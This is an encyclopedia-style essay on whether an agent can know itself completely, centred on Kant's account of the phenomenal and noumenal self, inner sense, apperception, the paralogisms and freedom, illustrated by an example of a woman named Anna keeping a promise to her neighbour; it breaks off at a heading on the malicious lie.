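# Self-knowledge as phenomenal rather than noumenal: can an agent know itself completely?

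## What complete self-knowledge would be

In philosophy, self-knowledge is knowledge of one's own mind and person, including what one thinks and wants, what sort of thing one is, and why one acts as one does. Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) argued that we know ourselves only as we appear to ourselves when we observe our own states, never as we are in ourselves. He also held that this limit does not prevent us from acting. Philosophers still dispute both claims, and logicians, physicists and psychologists have since argued for other limits, with different causes, on what an agent can know about itself. An agent is anything that acts in light of how it represents its situation, with a person as the usual example. Whether an agent could know itself completely depends largely on what "completely" covers, which some of Kant's vocabulary helps clarify.

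### Appearance and thing in itself

Kant distinguished appearances from things in themselves in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). An appearance is a thing as a knower perceives it, under the knower's own conditions of perceiving. A thing in itself is a thing considered apart from those conditions. Kant held that for human beings the conditions are space and time, and that neither belongs to things apart from our way of perceiving them. One of his main arguments came from geometry. We know without checking that two straight lines cannot enclose a space, and we know that this is necessarily so. Kant thought this knowledge was possible only if space is something we bring to perception. The later discovery of consistent non-Euclidean geometries weakened that argument, though he had others.

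Kant's own example is a rainbow in a sunny shower. He thinks it is correct in physics to call the rainbow a mere appearance and the rain the thing in itself, because the coloured band depends on where the observer stands and the drops do not. But in Kant's own sense the rain is as much an appearance as the rainbow, because the drops are round and fall through space, and so are also objects under our conditions of perceiving. A better microscope would not reveal the thing in itself, since anything it showed would again be in space and time.

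An appearance is not an illusion. Astronomers once said that Saturn had two handles, and they were wrong. Someone who calls a rose red is not wrong, as long as she means the rose in relation to our senses. Kant wanted his readers to think of space and time the way they think of the rose's redness, and he said that one's own soul does not merely seem to exist.

Complete knowledge of an appearance would still not be knowledge of the thing in itself. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and Christian Wolff, the leading German philosophers of the generations before Kant, had treated sense perception as a confused version of what the intellect grasps clearly. On that view, clearing up the confusion would let us know things as they are. Kant answered that even if an appearance became "completely transparent" to us, we would be no nearer to knowing the thing in itself. Knowledge can therefore fall short by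 having gaps or by being of the wrong kind, and filling the gaps does not change its kind.

Kant applied the distinction between phenomena and noumena to the self. The phenomenal self is the self as it appears to us, which we know by observing our states in time, such as irritation this morning, a sharp reply, and regret an hour later. The noumenal self is the self as it is in itself. Kant held that we can think of the noumenal self but cannot know it. His reasons depend on inner sense, his name for the capacity by which we observe our own mental states.

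The word "phenomenal" can mislead readers who know it from consciousness studies, where phenomenal consciousness means what it is like to be in a state, such as seeing red or smelling a rose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant*, Kant almost entirely ignored the metaphysical questions now raised about phenomenal consciousness. His phenomenal self includes habits, memories and decisions as well as sensations, and it is phenomenal only because we know it under our conditions of perceiving. "Conscious experience" is a less ambiguous name for the felt side of mental life.

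### Two senses of "noumenon"

"Noumenon" comes from a Greek word for something thought rather than perceived. Many writers use it interchangeably with "thing in itself", which is nearly right but blurs a distinction that matters for the self.

In the second edition of the *Critique*, Kant gave the word "noumenon" two senses. Both depend on intuition, his term for the immediate presentation of a particular thing, which in humans always comes through the outer or inner senses. In the negative sense, a noumenon is a thing insofar as it is not an object of our sensible intuition. In the positive sense, it is the object of an intellectual intuition, which would grasp a thing directly by thought. Kant held that we have no such intuition and cannot even understand how it would be possible. We can sense a thing only if it affects us, whereas an intellectual intuition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia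 of Philosophy's *Kant's Transcendental Idealism* explains, would bring its object into existence in the act of intuiting it. Kant thought that if anyone has this power, it is God.

Things in themselves are noumena in the negative sense because, on Kant's view, if something exists independently of our experience, our senses cannot present it as it is in itself. The two terms still differ in meaning, since "thing in itself" concerns whether a thing exists independently of our experience, and "noumenon" concerns what kind of intuition could present it.

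The negative sense commits us to very little. Kant called it a merely limiting concept, one that marks where the reach of the senses ends and gives no information about what is beyond. If I say I have a noumenal self in this sense, I mean only that I can consider myself apart from how I appear to myself in time. To claim knowledge of my noumenal self in the positive sense, I would have to claim intellectual intuition of myself, as some of Kant's successors did.

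### One object or two

Kant's readers have argued about the distinction since 1781. Stang (2022) remarks in *Thing and Object* that they do not even agree on what to call the competing interpretations. The usual division is between readings on which appearances and things in themselves are two kinds of object, and readings on which they are one object considered in two ways, as it appears to us or apart from how it appears.

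The choice between a two-object and a one-object reading matters more obviously for the self than for tables and raindrops. On a strict two-object reading, the person I observe and whatever I am in myself are distinct things, so it is hard to see why my observations should count as self-knowledge at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many two-object readers therefore make an exception for the self and allow that it is a single thing in itself that appears to itself. A one-object reading needs no exception, because the self I know as it appears is the same self I can only think of as it is in itself.

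One-object readers disagree, though, about how much I am missing. For Henry Allison, considering a thing as it is in itself only means leaving out our particular conditions of perceiving, and there is no further standpoint from which one could see how things "really" are. On his reading, it is doubtful that I am missing any fact about my inner nature. Rae Langton takes things in themselves to be substances with intrinsic properties, which we cannot know because we know things only through their relations. There is then a fact about my inner nature that I will never learn, and she argues that Kant regarded such ignorance as a genuine loss.

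James Van Cleve objects to views like Allison's that considering me apart from my shoes does not make me barefoot. Similarly, if I leave time out when I think about myself, it does not follow that I am timeless. A defender can reply that Kant needs only the weaker claim that temporal properties do not belong to me when I am considered in this way. But that claim may be too weak to be what Kant meant.

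### What Kant inherited

Kant's view of the self was surprising partly because philosophers had long treated self-knowledge as the best knowledge we have. René Descartes, in the *Meditations* (1641), found that he could doubt his senses and the existence of his own body, but not that he existed so long as he was thinking. He concluded that the mind is better known than the body. If I seem to see a piece of wax and there is no wax there, my seeming to see it still proves that I exist. Polt, in *The Role of Self-Knowledge in the Critique of Pure Reason*, describes the resulting view, in which I have immediate experience only of myself and what is in my mind, and must infer everything outside. Descartes relied on the goodness of God to justify that inference.

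David Hume looked for this well-known self and could not find it. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he reported that whenever he looked into himself he found some particular perception, of heat or cold, love or hatred, pain or pleasure, but never a self that had the perceptions. He concluded that a mind is a bundle of them. Hume kept part of Descartes' picture. As Polt points out, he still thought we could make justified claims about the impressions we are having, though not about real connections among things in the world.

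The German rationalists studied the self through reasoning rather than observation, in a discipline called rational psychology. Wolff, who claimed to have invented it, began this work before Hume wrote. PhilPapers' *Kant: Rational Psychology* also lists Martin Knutzen, who taught Kant, and Moses Mendelssohn, who wrote an influential book on the immortality of the soul. They aimed to learn what the soul is by analysing the bare thought "I think". They excluded observation because a single observed fact would have made the science partly empirical. According to Kant, their main conclusions were that the soul is a substance, that it is simple (it has no parts), and that it remains one and the same through time. Immortality seemed to follow readily from simplicity, since a thing without parts cannot be destroyed by being broken up.

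Kant called the rational psychologists' argument that the soul is simple their "Achilles", meaning their strongest. If each word of a line of verse is thought by a different person, nobody thinks the whole line. They concluded that a thought needs a single thinker to hold its parts together, and that this thinker cannot itself be made of parts. Kant agreed that a thought must be unified but denied that this shows the thinker has no parts. Several substances could work together to produce one thought without contradiction, so the unity of my thinking is compatible with many accounts of what does the thinking.

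Kant made a similar reply about substance. I can judge "I am tall", but "the tall is I" makes no sense; "I" always goes in the subject place. Kant accepted this as a fact about how the representation "I" works in judgments, but he thought the rationalists had mistaken it for a discovery that I am a substance, an entity that could never be a mere property or state of something else. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general lesson is that I can't find out whether I am such a substance by reflecting on the concept "I". Kant also agreed with Hume that we observe our states and not a subject that has them, so neither observation nor reasoning could reveal the nature of the self.

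### Four things a self-knower might know

All of this concerns what the self is, but people who ask whether someone could know herself completely are often asking about something else.

Suppose Anna has promised to help her neighbour move house on Saturday. On Friday evening a friend offers her a ticket to a concert at the same hour. She has not yet made up her mind.

Anna might want to know her inner nature, meaning what kind of thing makes her decisions. It may be a simple soul, only an organism, or something else. Descartes and Wolff thought they could answer this question. Kant denied that we know ourselves as we are in ourselves, and his denial applies first of all to this kind of knowledge.

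Anna might want a full description of herself, or at least of her present state, including every half-forgotten memory and firing neuron. Nobody has anything close to this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that Kant, in his *Anthropology* (1798), compared the mind to a vast map on which only a few places are lit up; we have to infer the rest from what we manage to do. The dark places are further states in time, not the noumenal self. If Anna could light them all, she would have a complete description of herself as an appearance, but she would be no closer to answering the question about her inner nature.

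She might want to know whether she will choose to carry boxes or listen to a quartet on Saturday. She could try to forecast this from her past conduct, as the neighbour might, or she could settle it by deciding.

She might also want to know her real motive. If she helps, it may be because she promised, because the neighbour gossips, or because she likes to think of herself as reliable, and she may sincerely believe it is the first when it is one of the others. Kant had doubts about this sort of self-knowledge too, separate from his doubts about knowing the self in itself.

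A limit on one of these need not limit the others. If the rationalists' proof had worked, Anna could be certain that she is a simple and immortal soul and still have no idea whether she will turn up on Saturday. The neighbour, who has no opinion about souls, may be right to expect her. Anna can also be sure that she will go without being sure why, or see clearly that guilt inclines her to go without knowing whether she will act on it. She hardly needs an inventory of her neurons to know that she is going because she promised.

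Connecting these kinds of self-knowledge takes further premises. If Anna's choice follows by fixed laws from her state on Friday and her surroundings, and if she knows the laws and has time to do the calculation, then a full description of her state and surroundings would let her predict her choice. (Learning the prediction might change her state, and the calculation would have to allow for that.) If motives are among a person's present states, a full description would include them. Both assumptions are open to dispute, and anyone who argues from one limit on self-knowledge to another has to defend an assumption of this kind. A proof that no agent can contain a full description of itself would not, on its own, show that Anna cannot know whether she will keep her word. Likewise, even if Kant is right that her inner nature is closed to her, she might still know every state she is in, what she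 will do on Saturday, and why.

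## 1781–1787: Kant's argument that we observe ourselves only as we appear

Kant started from an account of what it takes to know any object and applied it to the self, which Descartes had treated as a special case. He concluded that we do not know our inner nature, for reasons that have little to do with how hard it is to be honest with oneself. Part of the argument appeared in the first edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. He added the most explicit passages in 1787, and admitted there that the conclusion must have struck his readers as a paradox.

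### The argument in steps

1. To know an object, in the sense Kant called cognition, I need a concept of it and also an intuition that presents it. With the concept alone I can think of the object, but I can't tell whether anything matches my thought.
2. Human intuition is receptive. We can intuit a thing only if it affects us.
3. To know myself as an object, I therefore need an intuition of myself, and I can have one only if something affects my inner sense. What affects it is my own mind.
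4. Inner sense has a form, which is time. Whatever I find in myself, I find before, after or alongside something else, and this ordering comes from my way of intuiting and not from the thing I intuit.
5. So through inner sense I know myself only as I appear to myself in time, and I have no other intuition of myself from which I could learn more.

The third step looks contradictory, because it makes one mind both active and passive towards itself. Kant distinguished inner sense from self-consciousness, though he noted that psychologists usually treated them as a single capacity. He said he could not see why people found it so difficult to accept that we affect ourselves, since we do it whenever we pay attention. He wrote that nobody can think of a line without drawing it in thought. Someone who does this can also notice one part of the line coming after another, a succession that her own act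 produces in her inner sense.

Noticing one's own anger works in the same way. Suppose Anna does turn up on Saturday, and halfway through the morning she slams a car door and realises that she is angry. She was angry before she noticed, but noticing it took an act of attention. She then finds a run of resentful thoughts and an urge to go home, in a particular order. The annoyance began when she saw that her neighbour had packed nothing, it grew on the stairs, and it is now fading. On Kant's view, this ordered series is the anger as she knows it. She cannot notice it without this before and after, so she cannot compare the series with whatever her mind is like apart from time.

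Anna's anger may also be fading because she is looking at it. In his *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), Kant complained that observing a mental state alters and distorts it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self*. This is a separate difficulty, because even if Anna could watch her anger without disturbing it, her accurate view would still be of an appearance.

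### How much the argument depends on time

The second and third steps are not enough on their own, though Kant sometimes wrote as if they were. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* he says that whatever we represent through a sense is to that extent appearance, so we must either deny that we have an inner sense or accept that it shows us only as we appear. But a thermometer registers the warmth of a room only because the room warms it, and its reading can still be correct. My mind might likewise affect my inner sense in a way that showed me exactly what my mind is like. To rule this out, Kant needs the fourth step, the claim that inner sense adds something of its own.

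Kant's arguments about time resemble his arguments about space. He held that we could not experience two events as simultaneous or successive unless we already had a representation of time in which to place them. We can think of a time in which nothing happens, but not of an appearance outside time. We also know, without checking, that two different times cannot be simultaneous. Kant thought we could not know such truths in advance if time were a property that things have in themselves, because we would then have to encounter those things first.

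Even if Kant is right that we bring time to experience, it does not obviously follow that the mind in itself is not also in time. We might be built to represent our states in time, and they might also really be in time. Kant would reply that we could not know this, and that nothing in our knowledge of time would depend on it. That is enough to show that we don't *know* ourselves as we are, but not to establish his further claim that time does not belong to us as we are in ourselves.

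Kant offered another argument, which he called a confirmation. Everything we know through outer intuition consists of relations, such as a thing's location, its motion, and the laws governing that motion. Time also contains only relations, of succession and coexistence. But relations alone cannot tell us what a thing is in itself. The argument fits Langton's reading of Kant well, since it makes the unknown part of me an intrinsic nature behind the relations. It will not persuade anyone who doubts that things have such a nature.

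The argument is meant to apply beyond human beings, though how far is uncertain. Kant thought that all finite thinking beings might have to intuit things in space and time, as we do, but he said we cannot decide whether this is so. Any with other forms of intuition would still know themselves only as they appeared under those forms. An agent would escape this limit only if it had intellectual intuition, meaning that its consciousness of itself produced everything there was to find in it, so that it could learn about itself without receiving anything.

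### What "I think" adds

When Anna notices her anger, she also takes it to be hers. Kant called this consciousness of oneself as the one who is thinking "apperception", a term he took from Leibniz. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with pain. On Kant's view, an animal can feel pain and pull away because of it, but it cannot think of the pain as its own state. In a 1789 letter to his former student Marcus Herz, Kant imagined being such an animal. His representations might follow one another in an orderly way, and even influence his feelings and desires, while he remained unaware of his own existence.

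In the *Anthropology*, Kant described inner sense as consciousness of what we undergo and apperception as consciousness of what we are doing. Apperception requires no separate look inward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant seems to have thought that one ordinary act of representing can make me conscious of several things. If I am reading words on a screen, that experience is all I need to be conscious of the words, of my seeing them, and of myself as the one who sees them.

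Apperception matters to Kant because thinking requires someone to hold several things together. His example is counting. If Anna counts the boxes in the hall but forgets, at each box, that she has added it to the ones before, she will never reach a total. The separate counts must belong to one consciousness, which Kant expressed by saying that the "I think" must be *able* to accompany all my representations. Anna doesn't have to think about herself while she counts, but she must be able to recognise each count as her own.

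Kant agreed with Hume that we never observe the subject of our states. If I was bored an hour ago and am hungry now, I am aware only indirectly, through the way my states fit together, that one subject had both. But Kant argued, against Hume, that association alone could not make them fit together in the right way. Someone may come to associate holding a stone with a feeling of weight, which is a habit linking two of her own states. To judge that the stone is heavy, she has to combine those states into a thought about the stone, and combining is something a subject does.

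According to Kant, Anna learns almost nothing about herself from apperception. Through it, he wrote, I am conscious only "that I am", not of how I appear or what I am like in myself. This consciousness is a thought without an intuition, and by the first step of his argument, such a thought is not cognition of anything. Kant added that my existence is not mere appearance, still less an illusion, but to find out anything about *how* I exist, I have to go back to inner sense and its order in time.

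The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Kant's remarks on how the word "I" refers to explain how I can be conscious of myself in neither of these ways, even though the two seem to cover every option. I can pick myself out by a description, such as the person in the mirror or the person born in a certain town on a certain day. When I think "I am hungry", I need no such description. Kant wrote that in attaching "I" to our thoughts we designate the subject without noting any quality in it. The representation "I" is simple and gives us no variety of features to examine. Sydney Shoemaker and John Perry reached closely related conclusions about "I" in 1968 and 1979. If I can refer to myself while ascribing nothing to myself, I can be conscious of the thing that I am without knowing anything about what it is like.

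Kant saw that this prevents us from inspecting the "I" itself. He described "this I or he or it (the thing) which thinks" as an unknown X, which we know only through the thoughts we ascribe to it. Any judgment we make about this X already uses the representation "I", so our attempts to form a concept of it are circular.

Kant still has to explain how the Anna who pays attention can be the same person as the Anna whose anger she observes. If they are different, she has not observed *herself*. Kant asserted that they are the same subject. He said that explaining how is no more and no less difficult than explaining how I can be an object to myself at all, and that every theory has this difficulty. This is a fair reply to a rival, but it doesn't explain how the two Annas are the same person.

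### Where the proof of a simple soul fails

Kant thought that the emptiness of "I" also explained the mistakes of rational psychology. He called its main arguments paralogisms. A paralogism, in this sense, is an argument that looks valid only because a term changes its meaning between the premises. The second of the four concerns simplicity, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out along these lines:

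1. A subject whose action can never be the joint action of several things is simple.
2. The thinking self is such a subject.
3. Therefore the thinking self is simple.

The problem is that the argument uses "subject" in two senses. In the first premise it has to mean a thing that exists and acts, because only a thing can have or lack parts. The second premise is plausible because whenever I think, I represent the thinking as done by one "I", and I can't represent it as done by several thinkers together. But that concerns the role of "I" in my thoughts, and it leaves open whether the thing "I" refers to has parts.

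A rationalist will want to defend the second premise in its stronger sense by appealing to the "Achilles" argument. But Kant could suppose without contradiction that several substances produce one thought, so the claim that a thought needs a partless thinker isn't true by definition. According to Kant, anything else we know independently of experience depends on the forms of intuition or on the categories, the basic concepts (such as cause and substance) that we use in thinking of any object, and the claim follows from neither. He also held that we can't learn it from experience, because we have no intuition of the thinking subject. A rationalist could reject Kant's list of the ways we know things, but his first point is harder to reject, because anyone who believes that brains think already accepts that something with billions of parts can have a single thought.

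We still naturally feel that we are simple, meaning that we have no parts. On Kant's account, we feel this because the representation "I" has so little content that it has no parts. But a word that mentions no parts can still name something that has them. Kant classed such mistakes as transcendental illusions, which arise when we mistake a requirement on our own thinking for a fact about things in themselves. He expected the illusion to persist even after he had exposed it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he compares it to the rising moon, which looks larger even to an astronomer who knows that it isn't.

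The third paralogism is an argument that the soul lasts as the same person because I am conscious of being the same self at different times. Kant replied that I would think of myself in this way even if no single thing had lasted. An elastic ball can pass all of its motion to another ball that it strikes. Kant similarly imagined a series of substances, each passing all of its states, and the consciousness of them, to the next. The last substance would remember all of these states as its own, although it had only just received them. Kant did not claim that this happens, only that my consciousness of being the same self cannot rule it out.

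These replies do not support materialism, since the unity of my thinking does not show whether I am a material or an immaterial thing. Kant believed that the soul is simple and survives death, and he found materialism repugnant, but he denied that anyone could prove such beliefs by theoretical argument.

In 1787 Kant wrote that a proof, independent of experience, that all thinking beings are in themselves simple substances would be "the one unanswerable objection" to his whole critique. He had concluded that we can have knowledge independent of experience only about objects of possible experience. A successful proof about the soul in itself would be a counterexample, and metaphysicians could then reasonably seek similar proofs about God or the origin of the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant also wanted to protect belief in immortality as a matter of faith,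 and he feared that if science could reach such questions at all, it would supply reasons for doubt. This motive may explain why he insisted on the limit so strongly, but his diagnosis of the paralogisms does not depend on it.

### Lambert's objection: do our own states not change?

Kant had first claimed in 1770, in the dissertation for his professorship at Königsberg, that time is only a form of intuition. The mathematician and philosopher Johann Heinrich Lambert wrote to him that autumn and objected that all change requires time, so if any change is real, time is real. He argued that even someone who doubts that anything changes in the outside world must admit that her own representations begin and end. Some change is therefore real, and so is time.

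Moses Mendelssohn made a similar point in December. In his view, a finite mind has successive thoughts and represents things, but other minds and God also represent it. He concluded that the succession of its thoughts must be objective, and not just the way the mind appears to itself.

The objection is more serious than the parallel one about space would be, as Bader explains in *Self-knowledge in §7 of the Transcendental Aesthetic*. My representation of a large house need not be large, so I can treat size and shape as belonging only to what I represent. Change is harder to treat this way. If I first represent a closed door and then an open one, it seems that *I* have changed, whether or not the door has. Suppose Kant says that my representations are not really in time, and that I only represent them as being in time. My representations of them also seem to be in time. If he gives the same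 answer about these, he needs a third set, and so on without end. Bader takes this regress from H. A. Pistorius, who reviewed Kant's work in the 1780s and asked how representations could themselves be mere appearances. J. M. E. McTaggart, who argued in 1908 that time is unreal, saw that he faced the same difficulty.

Kant told Herz in 1772 that Lambert's objection was the most essential one anybody could raise against his doctrine. His published reply begins, "I grant the whole argument." Bader notes that this was a stock phrase in formal university debates, used when an opponent had proved something irrelevant. Kant agreed that time is real as the form of our inner intuition, and that I really do represent myself as changing. But he added in a footnote that when I say my representations follow one another, this means only that I am conscious of them as following one another. If I or another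 being could intuit me without this form, the states that I now represent as changes would appear without any change or time. This also gives him an answer to Mendelssohn, since God would not have to see our thoughts in succession.

He also explained why so many able readers had made the same objection. They thought they had to infer that outer things exist, whereas their own states were immediately clear to them. They were therefore willing to accept that space belongs only to how things appear, but not that time does. Kant held that both inner and outer sense show us only appearances, so we observe our own mental states, like tables, only as they appear to us and not as they are in themselves.

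Bader tries to stop the regress by distinguishing a mental state from what it represents. The states that belong to me as I am in myself are neither changing nor unchanging, because they are not in time. They represent things that are in time, such as my anger growing and fading. I am therefore conscious of a succession without having a succession of conscious states. Since the underlying states are not in time, no further representations are needed to put them there.

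This makes Kant's position consistent. It also shows that Lambert's argument depends on our being acquainted with our representations as they really are, which Kant denied. But the position is uncomfortable. Few things seem more certain to Anna than that she was calm at nine o'clock and angry at eleven, and she has to accept that this describes only how she appears to herself. She also can't form any idea of what a state outside time would be like, or of how it could represent one thing as coming after another. Kant would say that we should expect this if we don't know ourselves as we are. That is a fair answer for someone who already accepts his arguments about time, but it gives no extra reason to accept them.

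### Does Kant know too much about the mind?

In steps 2 to 4 of his argument, Kant claims that the human mind is receptive, that it affects itself, and that it orders what it finds in time. If these claims describe only the mind as it appears, it is hard to see how they could explain why we have appearances in time at all, because that mind would already be one of those appearances. If they describe the mind as it is, Kant seems to know something about himself that, by his own conclusion, he can't know.

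According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's official position commits him to saying that we know nothing about the structure and composition of the mind, but he in fact held that we know a good deal about the mind as it is. In his view, we know that it has forms of intuition, that it combines what it receives in certain ways, and that its consciousness must be unified.

One of Kant's remarks makes the difficulty worse. In a discussion of freedom that he wrote for the first edition and kept in 1787, he said that a human being knows the rest of nature only through the senses, but knows himself also through pure apperception, in acts that he cannot count as impressions of the senses. Yet in the passages he added in 1787, Kant wrote that consciousness of oneself is very far from being knowledge of oneself.

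The encyclopedia suggests two solutions. Kant could say that we know these things about the mind only by inference, without intuiting them, as conditions that must hold for us to have the experience we do. Or he could distinguish what the mind does from what it is made of. Someone who types sums into a sealed calculator can work out that it adds and stores intermediate results without knowing whether it contains gears or circuits. Similarly, I might know that my mind combines representations into one consciousness without knowing whether it is a simple soul, a brain or something else.

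The calculator reply works well against the rational psychologists, who made claims about what the soul is made of, but less well when applied to time. Kant described the mind as running through what it receives and holding it together, and in the counting example Anna has to remember the earlier boxes. These sound like processes with earlier and later stages. A description of what a calculator does can leave out its materials but not the order of its operations. If the mind in itself is not in time, then "combining" must mean something that involves no sequence, and it is not clear what that would be.

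The inference reply implies that, if the inference succeeds, we learn something true about the mind that makes appearances possible. This may not be cognition in Kant's technical sense, but it is more than the bare thought that I exist. *Is Kant's Theoretical Doctrine of the Self Consistent with His Thesis of Noumenal Ignorance?* accepts a version of this consequence. It treats the subject of apperception as a dimension of the noumenal self and argues that Kant's claim of ignorance, read carefully, is compatible with this. It holds that the predicates that apply to me simply as a thinker are logical, though of an unusual kind. If being the one subject of my thoughts is such a predicate, I can apply it to myself as I am and still know nothing of my nature as an object.

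A narrower reading of this sort also helps with the passage on freedom. In a footnote of 1787, Kant wrote that I can represent to myself the spontaneity of my thinking, meaning that the thinking is my own act, and that this is why I call myself an intelligence. He denied that I have any intuition of what is active in me before it acts. Perhaps this awareness of acting is all he meant when he said, in the passage on freedom, that we know ourselves through apperception. He would then be using "knows" more loosely there than elsewhere. That is possible in a book as uneven as the *Critique*, though he had a chance to correct the wording.

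All these replies require Kant to give something up. The literal claim that we know nothing about ourselves as we are in ourselves is inconsistent with his own theory of the mind. He can still answer Wolff with the weaker claim that we have no intuition of ourselves as we are, and so cannot tell whether we are simple or composite, material or immaterial.

### Whether inner sense presents a self

In 1781 Kant wrote that inner sense can give us no standing or abiding self in the stream of inner appearances. He also wrote, in both editions of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, that it gives no intuition of the soul as an object. Many readers have concluded that Kant's phenomenal self is much like Hume's bundle, a series of states with nothing that has them. On this reading, Anna could observe anger, guilt and relief, but not an Anna who goes through them.

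Chignell (2017), in *Can't Kant Cognize Himself?*, argues against this conclusion. He grants that only changing states are *given* in inner sense. But on Kant's theory we regularly know more than is given to us. When I look at a table, I strictly perceive a series of colours and shapes, but I still know a lasting table that has them. Chignell sees no reason to treat the inner case differently. Through a series of inner states I can know the lasting self that has them, as long as I remember that this self is also an appearance.

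He has a good deal of textual support. Kant dropped the remark about the stream from the second edition. Elsewhere he described the thinking self as given to inner sense as a "substance-in-appearance". In the *Prolegomena* (1783) he said we can prove the soul persists, but only during life, because death is the end of all our experience. The substance in these passages is only whatever lasts through the changes we experience, not the rationalists' simple and indestructible soul.

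Chignell also argues from causation. When I see a ship move past, the ship causes a state in me. On one plausible reading of Kant, causes and effects always involve substances, so that state must belong to a substance. The obvious candidate is an empirical self. A mere bundle of states is not a substance, and the substance can't be my noumenal self because the causal relation is part of the world as we experience it.

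Critics influenced by P. F. Strawson object that I can identify the ship again later, but not this self. Chignell answers that my certainty about the ship has the same weakness. Somebody could have swapped it for an exact duplicate while I looked away, yet I can still recognise it when no swap has happened. The self even has something like the ship's continuous path. I may remember thinking about prime numbers, then about numbers in general, and find that I am now counting. The comparison is reasonable, although other people can watch the ship while I look away, and nobody else can observe my inner sense. I have to rely on memory, which would be misleading in Kant's imagined series of substances. This matters less for Anna than it did for the rationalists, who wanted certainty about a soul that would outlast the body. She wants only to know that she is the person who was calm at nine o'clock.

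If Chignell is right, Kant's Refutation of Idealism also faces a problem. Kant added this argument in 1787 to prove, against Descartes, that there are objects outside us. He argues that to be aware that my experiences occurred in a definite order, I must perceive something that lasts. I find only changing representations in myself, and I need something else against which to date them, so he concludes that I must perceive lasting things in space. But if I can know a lasting self through inner sense, it seems that I could date my experiences against that self instead. Kant cannot easily reply that the self is never strictly given in perception, since on Chignell's account the same is true of lasting things in space. Chignell concludes that most of the leading interpretations of the Refutation must be abandoned.

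Kant may still be right about a more modest claim, that we have to work out when our inner states occur and how long they last from changes we perceive in things outside us. Anna knows that she has been angry for two hours because her anger began when she opened her neighbour's front door and saw the shelves still full.

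## 1785–1797: Kant on acting without knowing oneself as one is

Anna is angry and wants to go home, but she has to decide whether to stay and help. In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785), a short book on the basic principle of morality, Kant argued that someone like Anna can decide this without knowing what she is in herself. He also held that people can never be certain they have acted from a good motive, and in 1797 he added that they have a duty to know themselves. The last two claims are hard to reconcile, and scholars still disagree about how to do it.

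### Acting under the idea of freedom

Moral laws seem to apply only to agents who are free, and nobody can tell by observing herself whether she is free. Kant had set out the difficulty in the *Critique of Pure Reason* as two opposed arguments, which he called the third antinomy. The first is that if every cause is an event with an earlier cause, the series of causes is never complete, so something must be able to begin a series by itself. The second is that such a beginning would have no connection with what came before it and would break the order that makes experience possible. Kant answered that natural laws govern everything that appears, including the agent, but that the same agent, considered as a thing in itself, might still be free. This showed at most that freedom is not ruled out.

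In the *Groundwork*, Kant first argued that if we are free, moral laws apply to us. A will is the kind of causality that rational living beings have, and it is free if it can act without outside causes determining it. But causes operate according to laws, so a free will must have a law too. Since this law cannot come from outside, the will must give it to itself. Kant thought the only law that fits this description is to act only on principles, which he called maxims, that could also hold as laws for everyone. He concluded that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing.

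Kant argued that a rational being has to *regard* itself as free, though he did not prove that anyone is free. If Anna concludes that she may leave, and then comes to think that only her headache made her conclude this, she will stop treating it as a conclusion and reconsider. According to Kant, a rational being cannot knowingly let something outside its reason direct its judgments or its decisions about what to do. To ask whether she should stay, Anna has to treat the answer as hers to give. Kant called this acting under the idea of freedom.

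Kant then claimed that a being who can act only under the idea of freedom is, for practical purposes, really free. Every law that would apply to a being whose freedom had been proved also applies to this one. He explained in a note that he therefore did not have to prove freedom theoretically. Similarly, a juror has to weigh the evidence and avoid wishful thinking whether or not natural causes have already settled her verdict, and a proof that they had would not tell her how to vote.

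The argument works better for obligation than for blame. If Anna cannot deliberate without treating the choice as open, it makes sense for her to ask what she ought to do. But if she leaves and her neighbour blames her, the neighbour assumes she could have stayed. That is a claim about Anna, and her having to treat the choice as open does not make it true. Kant needed to show at least that it could be true.

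### Two standpoints

Kant worried that his argument might be circular, because we think of ourselves as free in order to think of ourselves as under moral laws, and then think these laws apply to us because we are free. His way out was to ask whether we take one standpoint when we think of ourselves as free causes and another when we observe our actions as events.

Kant thought that even a very ordinary mind could see the difference between things as they appear and things as they are in themselves. What the senses give us comes whether we want it or not, and shows us things only as they affect us. Kant repeated that the same is true of inner sensation. A person should not claim to know himself through it as he really is, since he does not create himself, but he still has to assume that his "I" as it is in itself underlies these appearances.

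But a person also finds that he has reason, which produces ideas that go far beyond anything the senses could supply. Insofar as he is active in this way, he must count himself part of what Kant called the intelligible world, meaning things as they are apart from how they affect our senses. He knows nothing more about that world. He can therefore consider himself from two standpoints, as part of the sensible world under laws of nature and as part of the intelligible world under laws that come from reason alone.

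An agent needs both standpoints to think that she *ought* to do something. If Anna belonged only to the intelligible world, she would always do what reason required, and "ought" would have no use. If she belonged only to the sensible world, her strongest desire would determine what she did. She thinks "I ought to stay" because reason requires her to stay and she also wants to go. Kant added that a person does not hold himself responsible for having such desires, but does for letting them influence his maxims against the law. On this view, Anna is not at fault for feeling resentful, though she would be if she broke her promise out of resentment.

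Kant thought that even a hardened scoundrel takes up both standpoints. When someone shows him examples of honesty or kindness, he wishes he were like that too, though his inclinations prevent it. In wishing this, he recognises the authority of a law he breaks.

For Kant, the concept of an intelligible world is "only a standpoint" that reason has to take in order to think of itself as practical. Reason may think of itself as belonging to that world, but it would overstep its limits if it tried to perceive itself there. He held that we can't explain how freedom is possible, or how a thought about what everyone should do could make anyone want to do it. We can only answer people who claim to have proved freedom impossible, by pointing out that they are still treating the agent as an appearance when we ask them to consider her as a thing in itself.

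Yet Kant also wrote that the intelligible world contains the ground of the sensible world and of its laws, and that a person is his genuine self only as an intelligence. He used these claims to explain why the demands of reason should override a wish like Anna's to go home, rather than merely compete with it. The claims go beyond taking up a standpoint, so they are hard to reconcile with Allison's view that considering a thing as it is in itself is only a way of considering it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant treated our consciousness of the moral law as a "fact of reason" that needs no proof and argued from it that we must be free, whereas he had earlier tried to reach the law from the idea of freedom.

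### The malicious lie

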